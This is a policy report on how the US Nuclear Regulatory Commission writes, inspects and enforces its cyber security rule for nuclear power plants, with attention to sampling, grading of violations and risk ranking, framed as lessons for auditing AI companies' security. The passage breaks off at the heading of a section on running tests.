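# Cyber Security Inspections and Enforcement at US Nuclear Power Plants, and What They Suggest for Auditing AI Companies' Security

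## The rule, the regulator and how violations are classified

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's civilian nuclear power plants. In January 2026, 55 plants with a total of 94 reactors were operating, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026). All of them rely on digital equipment to run, monitor and guard the site. Since 2009, section 73.54 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.54, or the cyber security rule) has required each licensee, the company that holds a plant's NRC licence, to protect that equipment from cyber attack. NRC inspectors have checked plants against the rule since 2013, at first in part and later in full.

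That adds up to more than a decade of government inspections of how private companies defend computers whose failure could harm the public. People considering outside audits of AI companies' security have reason to study these inspections. Inspectors measured each site against an attacker the NRC had defined and a plan the licensee had submitted for that site, and what the inspections can teach depends on those two standards.

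### Sabotage, not theft

The NRC's cyber requirements began in February 2002, months after the September 11 attacks, when the agency ordered plants to deal with certain cyber vulnerabilities. A second order, in April 2003, added cyber attack characteristics to the "design basis threat", according to the NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-5061* (2018). This is the attacker a plant has to be ready for, defined in the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* as a set of adversary characteristics, equipment, attack mechanisms and tactics. The NRC withholds the substance of both orders, so outsiders cannot know exactly how capable a hacker the plants must plan for.

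The attacker's aim is public, though. At a power plant it is radiological sabotage, which means damaging the plant in a way that could release radiation. Two American fuel facilities that process highly enriched uranium must also defend against theft or diversion of the material, a threat the NRC does not set for power plants.

The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal to revise its security regulations, describes the design basis threat as focused on non-state actors. The rule requires protection only "up to and including" that threat. By that description, a plant could comply fully without building its defences to stop a foreign intelligence service.

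The rule, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* in the Code of Federal Regulations, is short. It covers both digital systems associated with safety, security and emergency preparedness, including offsite emergency communications, and support equipment whose compromise would harm any of those functions. Licensees must protect these systems and equipment from attacks that would corrupt or expose data or software, block access to systems, or disrupt how equipment runs.

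10 CFR 73.54 protects confidentiality only for the systems it covers. Coverage depends on what a system does, so the rule protects the configuration of a safety system from being copied, but not the customer records on a utility's billing computers. Separate sections of the same regulations govern the handling of sensitive documents about plant security.

Every plant now operating must follow the rule, but some future plants may not have to. The NRC has written a different cyber rule, section 73.110, for reactors licensed under Part 53, a framework for advanced designs that it finished in March 2026. The NRC now proposes to let new applicants under the older frameworks choose either rule.

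A companion section added in 2015 also requires licensees to notify the NRC of certain cyber events. As of June 2026, no licensee had reported an event under it. The NRC says this is because licensees have instead used the older reporting channels for safety and security events.

### From the threat to a single device

Following one device through the regulatory system helps to explain it. Many reactors have a backup pump that sends water to the steam generators when the normal supply fails, so that the reactor can keep shedding heat. Suppose a small digital controller sets that pump's speed. An attacker who altered the controller's software could leave the operators without cooling water when they needed it, which is a step towards a damaged core.

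The rule first requires the licensee to analyse its digital systems and identify which need protection. A *critical system* is a plant system that performs or supports a safety, security or emergency preparedness function. The backup water supply is one because it performs a safety function. Its controller is a *critical digital asset*, a digital component of a critical system that the licensee must protect. The laptop technicians use to load the controller's settings is probably one too, since a compromised laptop could load bad settings into the pump. The regulation's term is just "assets"; the longer terms come from the guidance.

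The licensee must then say in its *cyber security plan* what it will do about the controller. The licensee of each operating plant had to submit a plan and a proposed schedule for carrying it out by November 23, 2009. The plan must explain how the licensee will meet the rule given the site's conditions, and how staff would detect an attack, limit the damage, fix the weakness the attacker used and restore the equipment. The NRC reviews and approves the plan. The licensee also has working procedures and technical analyses that support the plan, including whatever it has written about our pump controller. It need not submit those for approval, but inspectors may examine them, and the Code of Federal Regulations requires the licensee to keep the supporting records until the NRC terminates the licence.

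Licensees could base their plans on the NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71 or on NEI 08-09, a template by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's policy association. The NRC reviewed the April 2010 version of NEI 08-09 at NEI's request and accepted it. The NRC Office of the Inspector General reports that 54 of the 55 operating plants used the NEI template and one used the NRC's guide. Inspectors therefore hold the licensee at nearly every plant to commitments that the industry's association drafted and the NRC accepted.

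Both documents list 147 *security controls*, divided into technical, operational and management safeguards. The NRC based its guide on a catalogue of controls that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes for federal information systems. For the pump controller, a technical control might limit who can log in and change the speed settings. An operational control might forbid technicians from plugging in an unscanned USB drive, and a management control might require a risk review before anyone replaces the controller with a newer model. Plants also keep their critical digital assets off external networks, including the internet, which is why the laptop and the USB drive deserve so much attention.

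The figure of 147 may change. The NRC's June 2026 proposal came with a draft update of Regulatory Guide 5.71 that would cut about 19 percent of the guide's controls. The NRC reasoned that some controls concern general computer hygiene more than plant safety or security. The public comment period closed on July 27, 2026. The draft would not by itself change what 54 plants have promised, because they based their plans on the other document.

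### What "high assurance" means

The rule requires licensees to provide "high assurance" that the covered systems are adequately protected. The commissioners who head the NRC treat this as equivalent to "reasonable assurance" of adequate protection, although it sounds stricter. "Reasonable assurance" is the phrase the agency uses for most of what it regulates.

The NRC's documents use both phrases without comment. The regulation uses "high assurance", but the 2026 proposal describes the same regulation as providing "reasonable assurance". The NRC also told Congress that plants' security programmes as a whole must provide "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" against the design basis threat.

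The approved plan for each plant determines what both phrases require there. Section 73.54 itself sets no probability with which a defence must hold and prescribes no trial attack that it must survive. The NRC Office of the Inspector General describes the inspection programme as a check that licensees comply with the regulation and have put in place what their plans describe. For the pump controller, the inspector checks whether the plant has applied the controls it committed to, and whether they do what the plan says they should.

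### Who does what

NRC headquarters makes the policy, and the four regional offices do most of the inspecting. The Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response, at headquarters, has had a Cyber Security Branch since 2013. The branch writes the inspection guidance, sets the training that inspectors need and sometimes sends its own staff on inspections. Regional inspectors lead the visits, and they also inspect electrical systems, digital instruments and fire protection.

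Contractors with specialist knowledge work alongside the inspectors, but they cannot speak for the NRC, and the agency's own staff remain responsible for the inspection. A separate Office of Enforcement oversees how the regions and headquarters handle violations.

NEI wrote the template and also argues the industry's case before the regulator. In 2014, for instance, it petitioned the NRC to change the rule so that it would cover fewer systems. The NRC (2021) denied the petition seven years later.

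The NRC's Inspector General audits the agency and does not inspect plants, so its 2026 report is evidence about how the NRC inspects, not an independent test of any plant's defences.

### Two scales for grading a problem

A *performance deficiency* is a licensee's failure to meet a requirement, or a standard it set for itself, that the licensee could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. If the NRC judges the deficiency more than minor, it becomes a *finding*, which the NRC grades. Suppose an inspector learns that a plant never restricted who could log in to a pump controller, although its plan committed it to do so. That is a performance deficiency because the plant could reasonably have foreseen and prevented it.

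The NRC usually grades a problem at an operating reactor with a colour that shows how much it matters for safety or security. For problems that do not fit the colour scale, it uses an older system of severity levels, known as traditional enforcement. The NRC's *Enforcement Manual* (2024) reserves this system for violations that had actual safety or security consequences, could hamper the NRC's oversight, or involved wilfulness. A forgotten login restriction would normally get a colour. If a technician had knowingly signed off a check of the controller that never took place, the NRC would use severity levels because the violation was wilful.

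| Grade | What it means | What normally follows |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low safety or security significance | The licensee corrects the problem; no further NRC action |
| White | Low to moderate significance | Additional NRC action, which can include extra inspections |
| Yellow | Substantial significance | Additional NRC action, depending on the plant's overall record |
| Red | High significance | Additional NRC action, depending on the plant's overall record |
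| Severity Level IV | More than minor, but with little or no potential for consequences | Usually a non-cited violation |
| Severity Level III | Actual or potential moderate consequences | Escalated enforcement, with a fine possible |
| Severity Level II | Actual or potential significant consequences | Escalated enforcement, with a fine possible |
| Severity Level I | Actual or potential serious consequences | Escalated enforcement, with a fine possible |

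Red is the most serious colour and Level I the most serious severity level, so a lower level number means a more serious violation. The two scales also lead to different kinds of response. For a finding above Green, the NRC consults its action matrix, which combines a plant's inspection findings with its reported performance data to determine how closely the agency will watch the plant. The most severe response in the matrix is an order to shut the plant down. Colour-coded findings do not normally lead to fines, which the NRC mostly reserves for traditional enforcement. However, it will consider a fine for any violation with actual consequences.

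The lowest category on both scales matters most for the cyber record. The NRC normally treats a violation as a *non-cited violation* if it is part of a Green finding or is rated Severity Level IV. The inspection report records the violation and briefly describes what the licensee has done or will do to correct it, if that is known by then. The licensee gets no formal notice of violation and pays no fine, but it has still broken a requirement and has to fix the problem.

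A licensee can receive a finding without a violation if it falls short of a standard it adopted voluntarily but breaks no regulation. The number of findings may therefore differ from the number of violations.

The NRC uses a separate procedure to decide whether a cyber weakness is Green or White, and that procedure is changing. In 2026 the commissioners approved a new way of documenting findings of very low safety significance, as part of a wider overhaul of reactor oversight. The NRC expected most of the overhaul to take effect on July 1, 2026.

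The NRC's public summary shows a security finding only as Green or "greater-than-Green", so a reader cannot tell a White finding from a Red one. The agency withholds the specifics to avoid giving attackers a list of weak points. That is sensible, but it means that most outside judgements about these inspections have to rest on totals.

### The inspections so far

- **2013–2015:** The NRC inspected plants against seven interim milestones, early steps that each had to complete before meeting its full plan.
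- **After the milestone inspections:** Inspectors made follow-up checks on whether plants had corrected the problems found.
- **2017–2021:** The NRC inspected each plant for full implementation of its cyber security plan.
- **2022–2025:** Cyber security joined the baseline inspections, the routine programme that every plant receives. Inspectors came every two years and completed two full cycles.
- **2026 onward:** Inspectors come every three years, in smaller teams. The NRC expects to carry out 19 cyber inspections a year, down from 27.

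## Milestone and full-implementation inspections, 2013–2021

The cyber security rule set a deadline for submitting plans but not for putting the protections in place. Each licensee proposed its own schedule, and the version the NRC approved set that plant's completion deadline. The deadlines varied widely. According to the NRC's *Description of Milestones 1–8 of 10 CFR 73.54 Implementation*, licensees had valid operational and technical reasons that differed from site to site.

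The work was also extensive. Licensees identified hundreds or thousands of critical digital assets at their plants, and most had promised to apply the 147 security controls to them. At a plant with 1,000 such assets, that meant 147,000 decisions about whether and how to apply a control.

Under this arrangement some plants could have gone years without much new protection. The NRC staff therefore worked with the industry on seven interim steps, Milestones 1–7, and every licensee committed to complete them by December 31, 2012. Full implementation of the plan became Milestone 8. Beardsley (2020), then chief of the NRC's Cyber Security Branch, explained in *U.S. Cyber Security Experiences* that the interim steps let plants first protect their most significant equipment from immediate threats while they built the rest of the programme.

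The NRC told NEI in December 2009 what it expected a schedule to contain. NEI, which had also drafted the template for the plans, produced one for the schedules in January 2011 and revised it in February, and the NRC accepted it. When the NRC approved a plant's plan and schedule, it also changed the plant's operating licence to require the licensee to carry out the plan in full. A licensee that wanted a later date for full implementation therefore had to ask the NRC to amend its licence.

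### The seven milestones

In February 2015 the NRC sent the Donald C. Cook plant in Michigan a letter, *Donald C. Cook Nuclear Power Plant, Units 1 and 2* (2015), to tell it what to have ready for its milestone inspection. The letter is a good guide to what inspectors could check at each step.

Milestone 1 was to form a cyber security assessment team, with members from operations, security, engineering, information technology, digital instruments and emergency preparedness. The mix makes sense for a device like the pump controller from the previous section, because an engineer knows what the pump must do in an accident and a computer specialist knows how someone might get into the controller. Inspectors could check the procedures that set up the team, the list of members and the qualifications each post required. They also asked for proof that each member had those qualifications, such as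 résumés, training records or industry certifications.

The team then had to identify the plant's critical systems and critical digital assets (Milestone 2). At Cook, the inspectors asked for a list of all digital assets, including those the plant had decided were not critical, and for the procedure the plant had used to sort them. They needed the full list because a device wrongly left off the critical list gets none of the later protections, and nobody can spot the mistake by reading the critical list alone. A device missing from the full list too would be harder to catch, since an inspector would have to come across it in the plant.

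Milestone 3 dealt with network boundaries. Plants group their digital equipment into security levels, with the most sensitive at the highest, and had to install devices that block or restrict traffic from lower levels to higher ones. Some used firewalls, which filter traffic. Others used data diodes, which physically pass data in only one direction, so reactor readings can reach an office network but nothing can travel back. Inspectors could study diagrams of the levels, details of the one-way device and the plant's explanation of any departure from its plan. They could also do a *walkdown*, a physical tour to compare the equipment with the documents.

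A data diode can't stop malware that a technician carries past it on a laptop, so Milestone 4 required controls on USB drives, laptops and portable test equipment. The Cook inspectors asked for the procedures and any training or promotional material given to staff. They could establish from those documents that the plant had rules for portable devices and had told staff about them, but not whether technicians followed the rules.

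For Milestone 5, plants extended their existing programmes against insider threats to cover digital equipment. Guards on their rounds could look for signs of tampering, and staff could put tamper tape on cabinets. The NRC again asked for procedures and training materials, and an inspector touring the plant could also check whether the tape was in place and intact.

Milestone 6 was the first to require security controls on individual devices, but only on a small number that the NRC drew from "target sets". A target set is a minimum combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably lead to radiological sabotage, such as serious damage to the reactor core. If our pump belonged to a target set, its controller needed the security controls.

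The inspectors at Cook planned to select some of these devices and go through the technical controls one at a time. If the plant had applied a control, it had to show the procedure. If it had used an alternative, it had to document why the alternative was acceptable. If it had decided a control was unnecessary, it had to provide an analysis showing that the attack route did not exist. For example, the plant might argue that the pump controller needed no defence against wireless attacks because the controller had no wireless hardware.

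Cook's licensee also got this step narrowed. In September 2012 it asked to apply only the technical controls by the deadline. The NRC agreed on December 13, less than three weeks before the milestones were due, so the operational and management controls could wait until full implementation.

Finally, Milestone 7 required plants to keep monitoring the same small set of equipment to make sure the controls worked. The NRC asked Cook for "objective evidence that the control is effective" and for the results of vulnerability scans. Of everything the NRC requested, the scan results come closest to a test of the equipment itself. But a scan searches for known weaknesses, so it does not show whether a determined attacker could find a new one or get around several defences in a row.

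### The first inspections

The NRC (2013) issued its instructions for inspecting the milestones, Temporary Instruction 2201/004, on January 3, 2013, three days after the deadline. Inspectors began work that month, had completed 21 inspections by December, and finished the rest by the end of 2015.

According to *Audit of NRC's Cyber Security Inspection Program for Nuclear Power Plants* (Dingbaum, 2014), the inspection team spent two separate weeks at the plant. In the first week it collected documents and got to know the site, its staff and its cyber security programme. In the second it followed up on questions, verified what it had read and presented any tentative findings to the licensee. The Security Issues Forum, an internal NRC meeting, then reviewed those findings for consistency.

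The NRC notified Cook by letter on February 24, 2015, more than four months before the inspection, and asked for the first documents by June 8. The information-gathering visit ran from June 22 to 26 and the inspection from July 6 to 10. The team consisted of two NRC inspectors and one cyber security contractor.

Dingbaum said each inspection took about 64 hours but did not specify whose time that included. Three people working on site for two full weeks would spend about 240 hours in total, so the figure probably leaves out much of the time spent. Either way, the NRC had few people for this work, with the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff in each of three regional offices and two in the fourth.

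The inspections were also narrow. Inspectors examined only a sample of the critical digital equipment connected with target sets. Some NRC staff told Dingbaum's auditors that they did not understand the basis for the sampling method. Others said the choice depended heavily on professional judgement and on how much time they had. Experienced inspectors can find problems well this way because they know where to look, but a sample chosen by judgement cannot support an estimate of how many devices across the plant have the same problem.

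Amy Roma, a lawyer specialising in nuclear regulation, told E&E News in 2017 that the first inspections had come with a gentler "learning curve" for both sides. The industry had never gone through a cyber inspection, and Roma recalled that many of the inspectors came from banking or other non-industrial backgrounds. But the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Cyber Security Inspections at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) describes the agency's own inspectors as having engineering backgrounds, so Roma may have been referring to the contractors.

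The NRC told Congress that inspectors found several violations of very low security significance in most of the inspections. The NRC used enforcement discretion for these violations because the requirements were new and licensees had made a good-faith attempt to meet them.

### Four lessons and a round of follow-up checks

About a year after the last milestone inspection, the NRC released material from a public meeting on what its staff had learned. Lawson-Jenkins, one of the agency's cyber security specialists, listed four lessons in the presentation *Lessons Learned During Milestones 1-7 Cybersecurity Inspections of Nuclear Power Plants*, and each was a need for better guidance.

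One need was for guidance on identifying digital assets. Besides knowing that a pump had a digital controller, a licensee had to know how the controller worked and which parts of its hardware, software and firmware an attacker might exploit. The analysis might also have to cover the tools technicians used to maintain the device, and even the vendor's website, where an attacker could plant malware.

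Plants also needed help choosing security controls, because they had identified thousands of critical digital assets. Lawson-Jenkins wanted licensees to analyse what each device did and what a cyber attack could do to it. NEI had written a method for this, NEI 13-10, which the NRC endorsed in 2014–2015. The method sorts devices by the consequences of losing them, so that less significant ones need fewer controls. Beardsley reported that most critical digital assets were classed as "indirect" and needed about 10 percent of the controls required for a safety or security device.

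This was a sensible way to direct effort towards equipment like the pump controller. It also made sorting mistakes more serious, since a device wrongly placed in the "indirect" category would lose about nine tenths of its controls.

Portable devices such as USB drives and laptops cross the "air gap", the physical separation between most of a plant's critical digital assets and outside networks. Lawson-Jenkins also called for a better definition of "portable device", secure ways to handle these devices, and a procedure for moving vendor files onto a drive that a technician would later plug into plant equipment.

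The last lesson was that plants needed guidance on how to tell whether their cyber security programmes worked. In Lawson-Jenkins's example, a licensee states that it has effectively protected a device from malware and cites as evidence six security controls it has put in place, including intrusion detection, protection against malicious code and the repair of known flaws. One of the six involves verifying that security functions work, which takes more than paperwork, but the example does not require anyone to try harmless test malware on a copy of the device.

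Dingbaum wrote in 2014 that some early problems reportedly came from mismatches between NRC and industry guidance, or from licensees misreading key technical definitions. Some of the early violations may therefore have reflected confusion about the requirements, so they are an uncertain measure of how easily someone could have attacked the plants.

Inspectors then carried out a second phase of inspections. The NRC's *Inspection Procedure 71130 Attachment 10 Cybersecurity* (2026) states that they verified that licensees had taken effective corrective action on the deficiencies from the milestone inspections. Its one-sentence account does not give the number of plants involved or of repairs that fell short. The follow-up meant that the NRC checked whether plants had fixed their problems even where it had relaxed the usual enforcement.

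### Moving the final deadline

The date for full implementation changed repeatedly. In *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission Cyber Security Roadmap*, Wiggins (2012) told the commissioners that full-implementation inspections would probably begin in fiscal year 2014. By May 2014 the NRC expected plants to finish their programmes between late 2014 and the end of 2017, and it planned trial inspections for spring 2015. The first ones took place in mid-2017.

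Individual licence amendments account for some of the movement. In October 2013 the NRC wrote eight criteria for judging requests to delay full implementation. *License Amendment Request* (Boyle, 2017) answers them one by one for Vermont Yankee, a closed plant where Boyle was in charge of decommissioning. A licensee had to identify which requirement needed more time, explain why, propose a new date, assess how the delay would affect security and describe how it ranked the remaining work. It also had to report how the programme had performed so far, which cyber problems were still open and which equipment changes the plant had finished or still had to make.

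Plants that had closed, or were about to, had an additional argument. Why protect equipment that would soon be switched off? By mid-2017 the industry had sought exemptions for at least nine plants on their way to decommissioning, according to E&E News. The requests with public dates or outcomes differed in how much relief they gave:

| Plant | What the licensee sought | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Donald C. Cook, Michigan (operating) | A later date for full implementation, requested January 2014 | Approved December 2014 |
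| Vermont Yankee, Vermont (closed) | July 31, 2019, instead of December 15, 2017; requested May 2017 | Approved December 2017 |
| San Onofre, California (closed) | A delay | Approved by mid-2017 |
| Kewaunee, Wisconsin (closed) | Removal of the cyber requirements | Approved by mid-2017 |
| Pilgrim, Massachusetts (due to close) | An exemption | Granted by mid-2017 |
| Oyster Creek, New Jersey (due to close) | An exemption | Under review in mid-2017 |

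Vermont Yankee's case is the best documented. The NRC had already amended the plant's cyber schedule in November 2014 and March 2016. The reactor had shut down permanently on December 29, 2014, and its owner, Entergy, expected to move all the used fuel from the plant's cooling pool into sealed casks by late 2018. Boyle argued that finishing the cyber work in 2017 would waste money, because many of the digital devices served the pool and would be taken out of service along with it. With the extension, Entergy would never have to finish protecting those devices.

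The physical danger had also fallen. Entergy calculated that even if the pool lost all its water, staff would have at least 10 hours to respond before the hottest fuel reached 900 degrees Celsius, the temperature it used to judge when radioactive material might begin to escape. The plant would also keep all the measures it had taken for Milestones 1–7, including isolating its critical devices from outside networks.

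Entergy also argued that the rule should no longer apply to Vermont Yankee, because it covers companies "currently licensed to operate" a plant. VTDigger (2017) reported that the NRC granted the 19-month extension, citing the lower accident risk, the smaller number of possible targets and the work already done. Vermont's public service commissioner, June Tierney, had no technical objection, although the state had fought the NRC and Entergy over other parts of the closure.

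That reasoning is sound for a closed reactor whose fuel has been cooling for years. It is weaker for Pilgrim and Oyster Creek, which were still running in 2017. An attack on a running reactor can do as much damage in its last year as in any other, so a request from such a plant had to rest mainly on how little time it had left. That summer, after reports of intrusions into nuclear companies' networks, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts, Pilgrim's home state, wrote to the NRC's chairwoman and other officials. He asked whether the NRC should be widening the cyber rule instead of narrowing it. Government officials said the hackers had not reached the safety systems that the NRC regulates.

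### Full-implementation inspections

Inspecting the complete plan was a much bigger job than inspecting the milestones. It covered all critical digital equipment with a safety, security or emergency preparedness function, not just equipment in target sets. It also covered the "balance of plant", which here means the equipment connecting the power station to the electrical grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the grid, had traditionally been responsible for that equipment.

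The NRC and the industry ran table-top exercises in 2016 and early 2017 to find out what would cause trouble. In May 2017 the NRC issued a provisional procedure, 71130.10P, and tried it that year at the South Texas Project and at Monticello in Minnesota. The Utilities Service Alliance, a cooperative that included both plants, reported good results with no significant issues. The NRC and the industry then suspended inspections to study what they had learned.

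Regular inspections followed in 2018. *Full Implementation Cyber Security Inspections* (Beardsley, 2018) lists 18 scheduled for that year, 24 for 2019 and 13 for 2020, for a total of 57 with the two pilots. By March 31, 2019, inspectors had visited 24 of the 57 licensees. The NRC had planned to finish in 2020 but did not finish until 2021.

Each team had two NRC inspectors and two contractors who served as technical advisers. As in the milestone inspections, they spent two separate weeks at the plant, and they also worked on the inspection before and after the visits. Preparation went badly at first because licensees sometimes did not understand what the NRC was asking for or did not have it in a usable form. A joint NRC and industry team responded by splitting the requests into three rounds, which Beardsley credited with making later inspections run more smoothly.

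Fourteen weeks before a visit under the new arrangement, the licensee would answer the inspectors' first request with general information about its programme and lists of its critical digital assets. The inspectors would choose a sample from the lists, giving most weight to plant safety. Their second request would cover documents for the chosen devices, and their third would list what they wanted ready when they arrived. If the pump controller was in the sample, they would look at it on site, interview the staff who knew it and read the plant's assessment of its security controls.

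They would also check the boundary devices between the controller's security level and the levels below it. The NRC Office of the Inspector General reported that inspectors examined how plants had configured these devices and sometimes read their logs, though not routinely for every device. Some plants put a monitoring device just after a one-way device to confirm that data flowed in only one direction.

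Inspectors reviewed the plant's cyber security programme as well as a sample of its equipment. They looked at how the plant trained its staff, managed its suppliers, documented its assessments and monitored its systems. They also reviewed table-top drills, in which staff talk through their response to an attack.

This method had two limits. The sample came from the licensee's own list of critical systems and devices, so inspectors could not select a device the licensee had left off. Before the inspectors arrived, the licensee also learned which devices they had chosen. Early notice helps the plant find the right documents and people, but it also gives staff time to put those devices in order. Inspectors who find them in good order therefore learn less about the rest of the plant than they would from a surprise visit.

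The written procedure covered every area of a cyber security programme. USA, whose cyber security team had access to findings from plants across the industry, reported that inspections in practice concentrated on problems inspectors had seen at earlier plants and on areas where the requirements were less clear. The Inspector General, however, described the inspections as covering the full scope of each programme. Both descriptions could be right if teams looked at every area but spent most of their time on a few. USA speaks for the inspected companies, but it had no obvious reason to understate how extensive the inspections were.

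Plants due for later inspection could learn from earlier inspections. USA kept a database of issues from every plant and compared them with its members' programmes. In 2018 it ran practice assessments at six sites, and that November it decided to rewrite its assessment procedure to match what the NRC was doing in the field. Beardsley noted that, as inspections continued through 2018 and into 2019, industry experience helped licensees find weaknesses in their assessments before the inspectors arrived.

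The guidance also changed during the inspections, as the industry issued additions to NEI 08-09. In 2019 the NRC agreed to accept, with some comments, new industry guidance on the stations that plants use to scan portable media. A plant inspected in 2020 therefore had clearer instructions than one inspected in 2018, and a better idea of what inspectors would ask. If later plants did better, they may have been more secure, better prepared for the inspection, or both.

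The NRC also struggled to predict how long an inspection would take. Its Office of the Inspector General compared the 18 inspections completed in 2018 with the range of hours estimated in the NRC's procedure and found that none fell within it. Twelve exceeded the range, four of them by more than 30 percent, and six fell below it.

The Inspector General attributed the variation to differences between sites in the state of licensees' documents and in how well licensees had prepared. Beardsley's account of the early inspections suggests how poor documents added time. Many plants' assessments of their critical systems and devices were incomplete or not detailed enough to support their choice of protections, so staff had to do more research and write new material for the inspectors. The uncertainty also affected licensees, who had to set aside people to support an inspection team for as long as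 it was on site. The NRC still kept the broad inspection until it had checked every plant against the plant's full plan.

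## The routine inspection since 2022, step by step

In January 2022 the NRC moved cyber security into its baseline programme and cut the inspectors' time at each plant from two weeks to one. It also narrowed the inspection's purpose to checking whether the licensee has kept its protections working as equipment, software and staff changed. Inspectors follow Inspection Procedure 71130.10. The NRC issued the current version on March 24, 2026, and backdated it to January 1.

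### From the first request to the final report

An inspection begins about four months before anyone arrives. The NRC Office of the Inspector General, whose auditors followed a 2025 inspection at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania from planning to final report, gives the standard timetable:

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| 120 days before the visit | The team sends its first request, for general information about the cyber security programme |
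| 12 weeks before | The licensee's answer is due |
| 8 weeks before | The team sends its second request, about the devices it has chosen |
| 4 weeks before | The licensee's answer is due |
| The Friday before | The team sends its third request, with any outstanding questions |
| Day 1 | The licensee's answer is due |
| Day 1 to the middle of day 4 | The team tours equipment, interviews staff and discusses concerns with the licensee |
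| Rest of day 4 and the morning of day 5 | The team settles its findings |
| Day 5 | The team presents them at an exit meeting |
| Within 45 days of the end of the inspection | The NRC issues its report |

On this timetable the licensee has 36 days to answer the first request, although the NRC has often sent that request late. If the team then chose the backup water supply from the earlier example, the second request might be for the plant's analysis of the pump controller and a record of every change to its software.

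Inspectors delete or dispose of a licensee's material once they have issued the report, according to July 2026 replies by NRC staff on the web page for the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) Cybersecurity Inspection Program*. The agency keeps only the cyber security plan. This presumably reduces the risk of a leak, but it also means that each new team starts almost from scratch. The team cannot compare the current network diagram with the one the previous team saw unless the plant supplies both.

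In February 2026, the staff shortened the first request and moved the more detailed questions to the second request. By then, the team knows which systems it wants to examine and can ask only about those.

At the plant, the inspectors could open the pump controller's cabinet, compare its cables with the network diagram and ask a technician to explain how new settings are loaded. If the answer raised another question, the inspectors would include that question in a fourth request, which the licensee has to answer while the team is still there. The findings the team presents on the fifth day can still change, because the Cyber Security Issues Forum reviews them afterwards.

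The NRC budgets 70 hours of on-site work for all this, or about 35 for each of its two inspectors. This excludes the contractor's time. The NRC separately records the time spent on preparation and report writing.

### What the inspectors verify

The 2026 procedure has three compulsory areas. In the first, inspectors largely review the plant's own monitoring. Licensees must regularly check that a sample of their security controls is still in place. At least every 24 months, or as often as the plan specifies, they must also analyse whether the controls work. They must look for new vulnerabilities too. If a manufacturer announced a flaw in the pump controller's software, for example, inspectors would check that the notice reached the plant, that staff logged it in the plant's system for tracking problems, and that someone worked out how an attacker could reach the flaw. The plant would then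 have to fix the flaw or explain why its other defences were enough.

Inspectors next verify that the plant has maintained the layered defence described in its plan. The plant must be able to detect, delay, respond to and recover from an attack. The procedure accepts very different ways of detecting one. A plant may use automatic alarms that work in near real time, have staff check manually for signs of compromise, or demonstrate that it could detect an attack along a particular route. An attacker would have much more time at a plant that relied on periodic manual checks than at one with live alarms, yet both could comply if their plans allowed it.

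Under the same heading, inspectors verify the firewalls, air gaps and one-way devices between security levels. They also check who can log in to critical digital assets, whether the plant reviews its list of authorised users, and how it controls laptops and USB drives.

The last compulsory area is changes to critical digital assets. Before a plant modifies one, it must assess how the modification would affect security, including that of connected devices. Inspectors should look for a scan or assessment confirming that a repair removed the flaw before the device went back into service. If the plant bought new equipment, such as a pump controller, they should check that the request for bids and the contract contained security requirements, and trace how the maker developed and tested the equipment and how the plant received and stored it.

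The procedure's fourth area, a review of the programme as a whole, is optional, and inspectors need only consult their branch chief before including it. It covers changes to the cyber security plan, staff training, the work of the plant's cyber security assessment team and the response to incidents. Plants must test their incident response at least every 12 months, and inspectors who review it should watch a drill or run a table-top exercise.

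The procedure no longer has a separate section on corrective action. Under it, inspectors "may" review a sample of the problems a plant has recorded, to see whether staff evaluated and fixed them properly. The NRC's main response to most cyber violations is to require a correction, so somebody has to check that the plant made it. However, the team must review earlier violations when it plans the visit, which should bring some old problems back to its attention.

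### Choosing three systems

The team examines only three critical systems. One comes from the equipment with the strictest safety classification, one from a wider class that the NRC calls "important to safety", and one from the plant's security systems.

Inspectors begin with what has changed since the last visit. If the plant has made no design changes, they may search the National Vulnerability Database, a public US catalogue of software flaws, for weaknesses in equipment the plant uses. They also consult the resident inspectors, who work at the plant permanently, and a senior reactor analyst, one of the NRC's risk specialists. These sources partly make up for a weakness of the earlier inspections, in which teams drew their sample from the licensee's own list. An inspector can now use the NRC's risk model to find the equipment that matters most, then check which digital devices control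 it.

To rank safety equipment, the procedure suggests the Birnbaum measure. It comes from probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts estimate how often combinations of failures would damage a reactor core. In simple form:

**Birnbaum value = yearly core damage frequency with the component failed − yearly core damage frequency with it working**

The NRC treats a Birnbaum value above one in a million as significant. Suppose the model put the yearly chance of core damage at 10 in a million when the backup pump worked and 30 in a million when it had failed. The pump's Birnbaum value would be the difference, 20 in a million. That is twenty times the threshold, so the pump's controller would be a good choice for inspection.

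The Birnbaum value suits cyber security because it does not depend on the probability of an attack on a particular pump, which nobody knows. It estimates how much worse things would be if the pump failed.

The Birnbaum measure fits deliberate attack poorly in other ways, mainly because it assumes that one component has failed and the rest fail at their ordinary rates. For example, an emergency might happen once in 10,000 years and require at least one of two identical pumps, each of which fails once in 200 attempts. If one pump is out of service, the core is damaged only if the emergency happens and the other pump also fails by chance. Each pump therefore has a Birnbaum value of 0.5 in a million, below the threshold. An attacker who used one infected laptop to load bad settings into both pumps' controllers would raise the yearly chance of core damage to 100 in a million. The attacker might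 also be able to cause the emergency, in which case its natural rarity would offer no protection.

A hacked device can also fail in ways that mislead operators. Operators who see that a pump has stopped can try something else, but they may not know they need to if its controller shows normal flow while the pump delivers nothing. The laptop and the firewall probably have no Birnbaum value, because there is little reason to include them in a model of pumps, valves and power supplies.

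The procedure partly addresses this. Inspectors "should consider" the Birnbaum value, but they don't have to exclude everything below the line. They are also told to look at boundary devices, monitoring tools and complex systems with many connections. The procedure notes that risk figures may not exist for security and emergency equipment, so inspectors consider what the plant would have to do if that equipment failed.

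Inspectors may leave out devices classed as low-consequence and limit moderate-consequence ones to 10 percent of the sample. This is a reasonable way to spend 70 hours if each device is isolated from the others, but it is riskier if an attacker can use a minor, lightly protected device to reach an important one.

### The option to run a test

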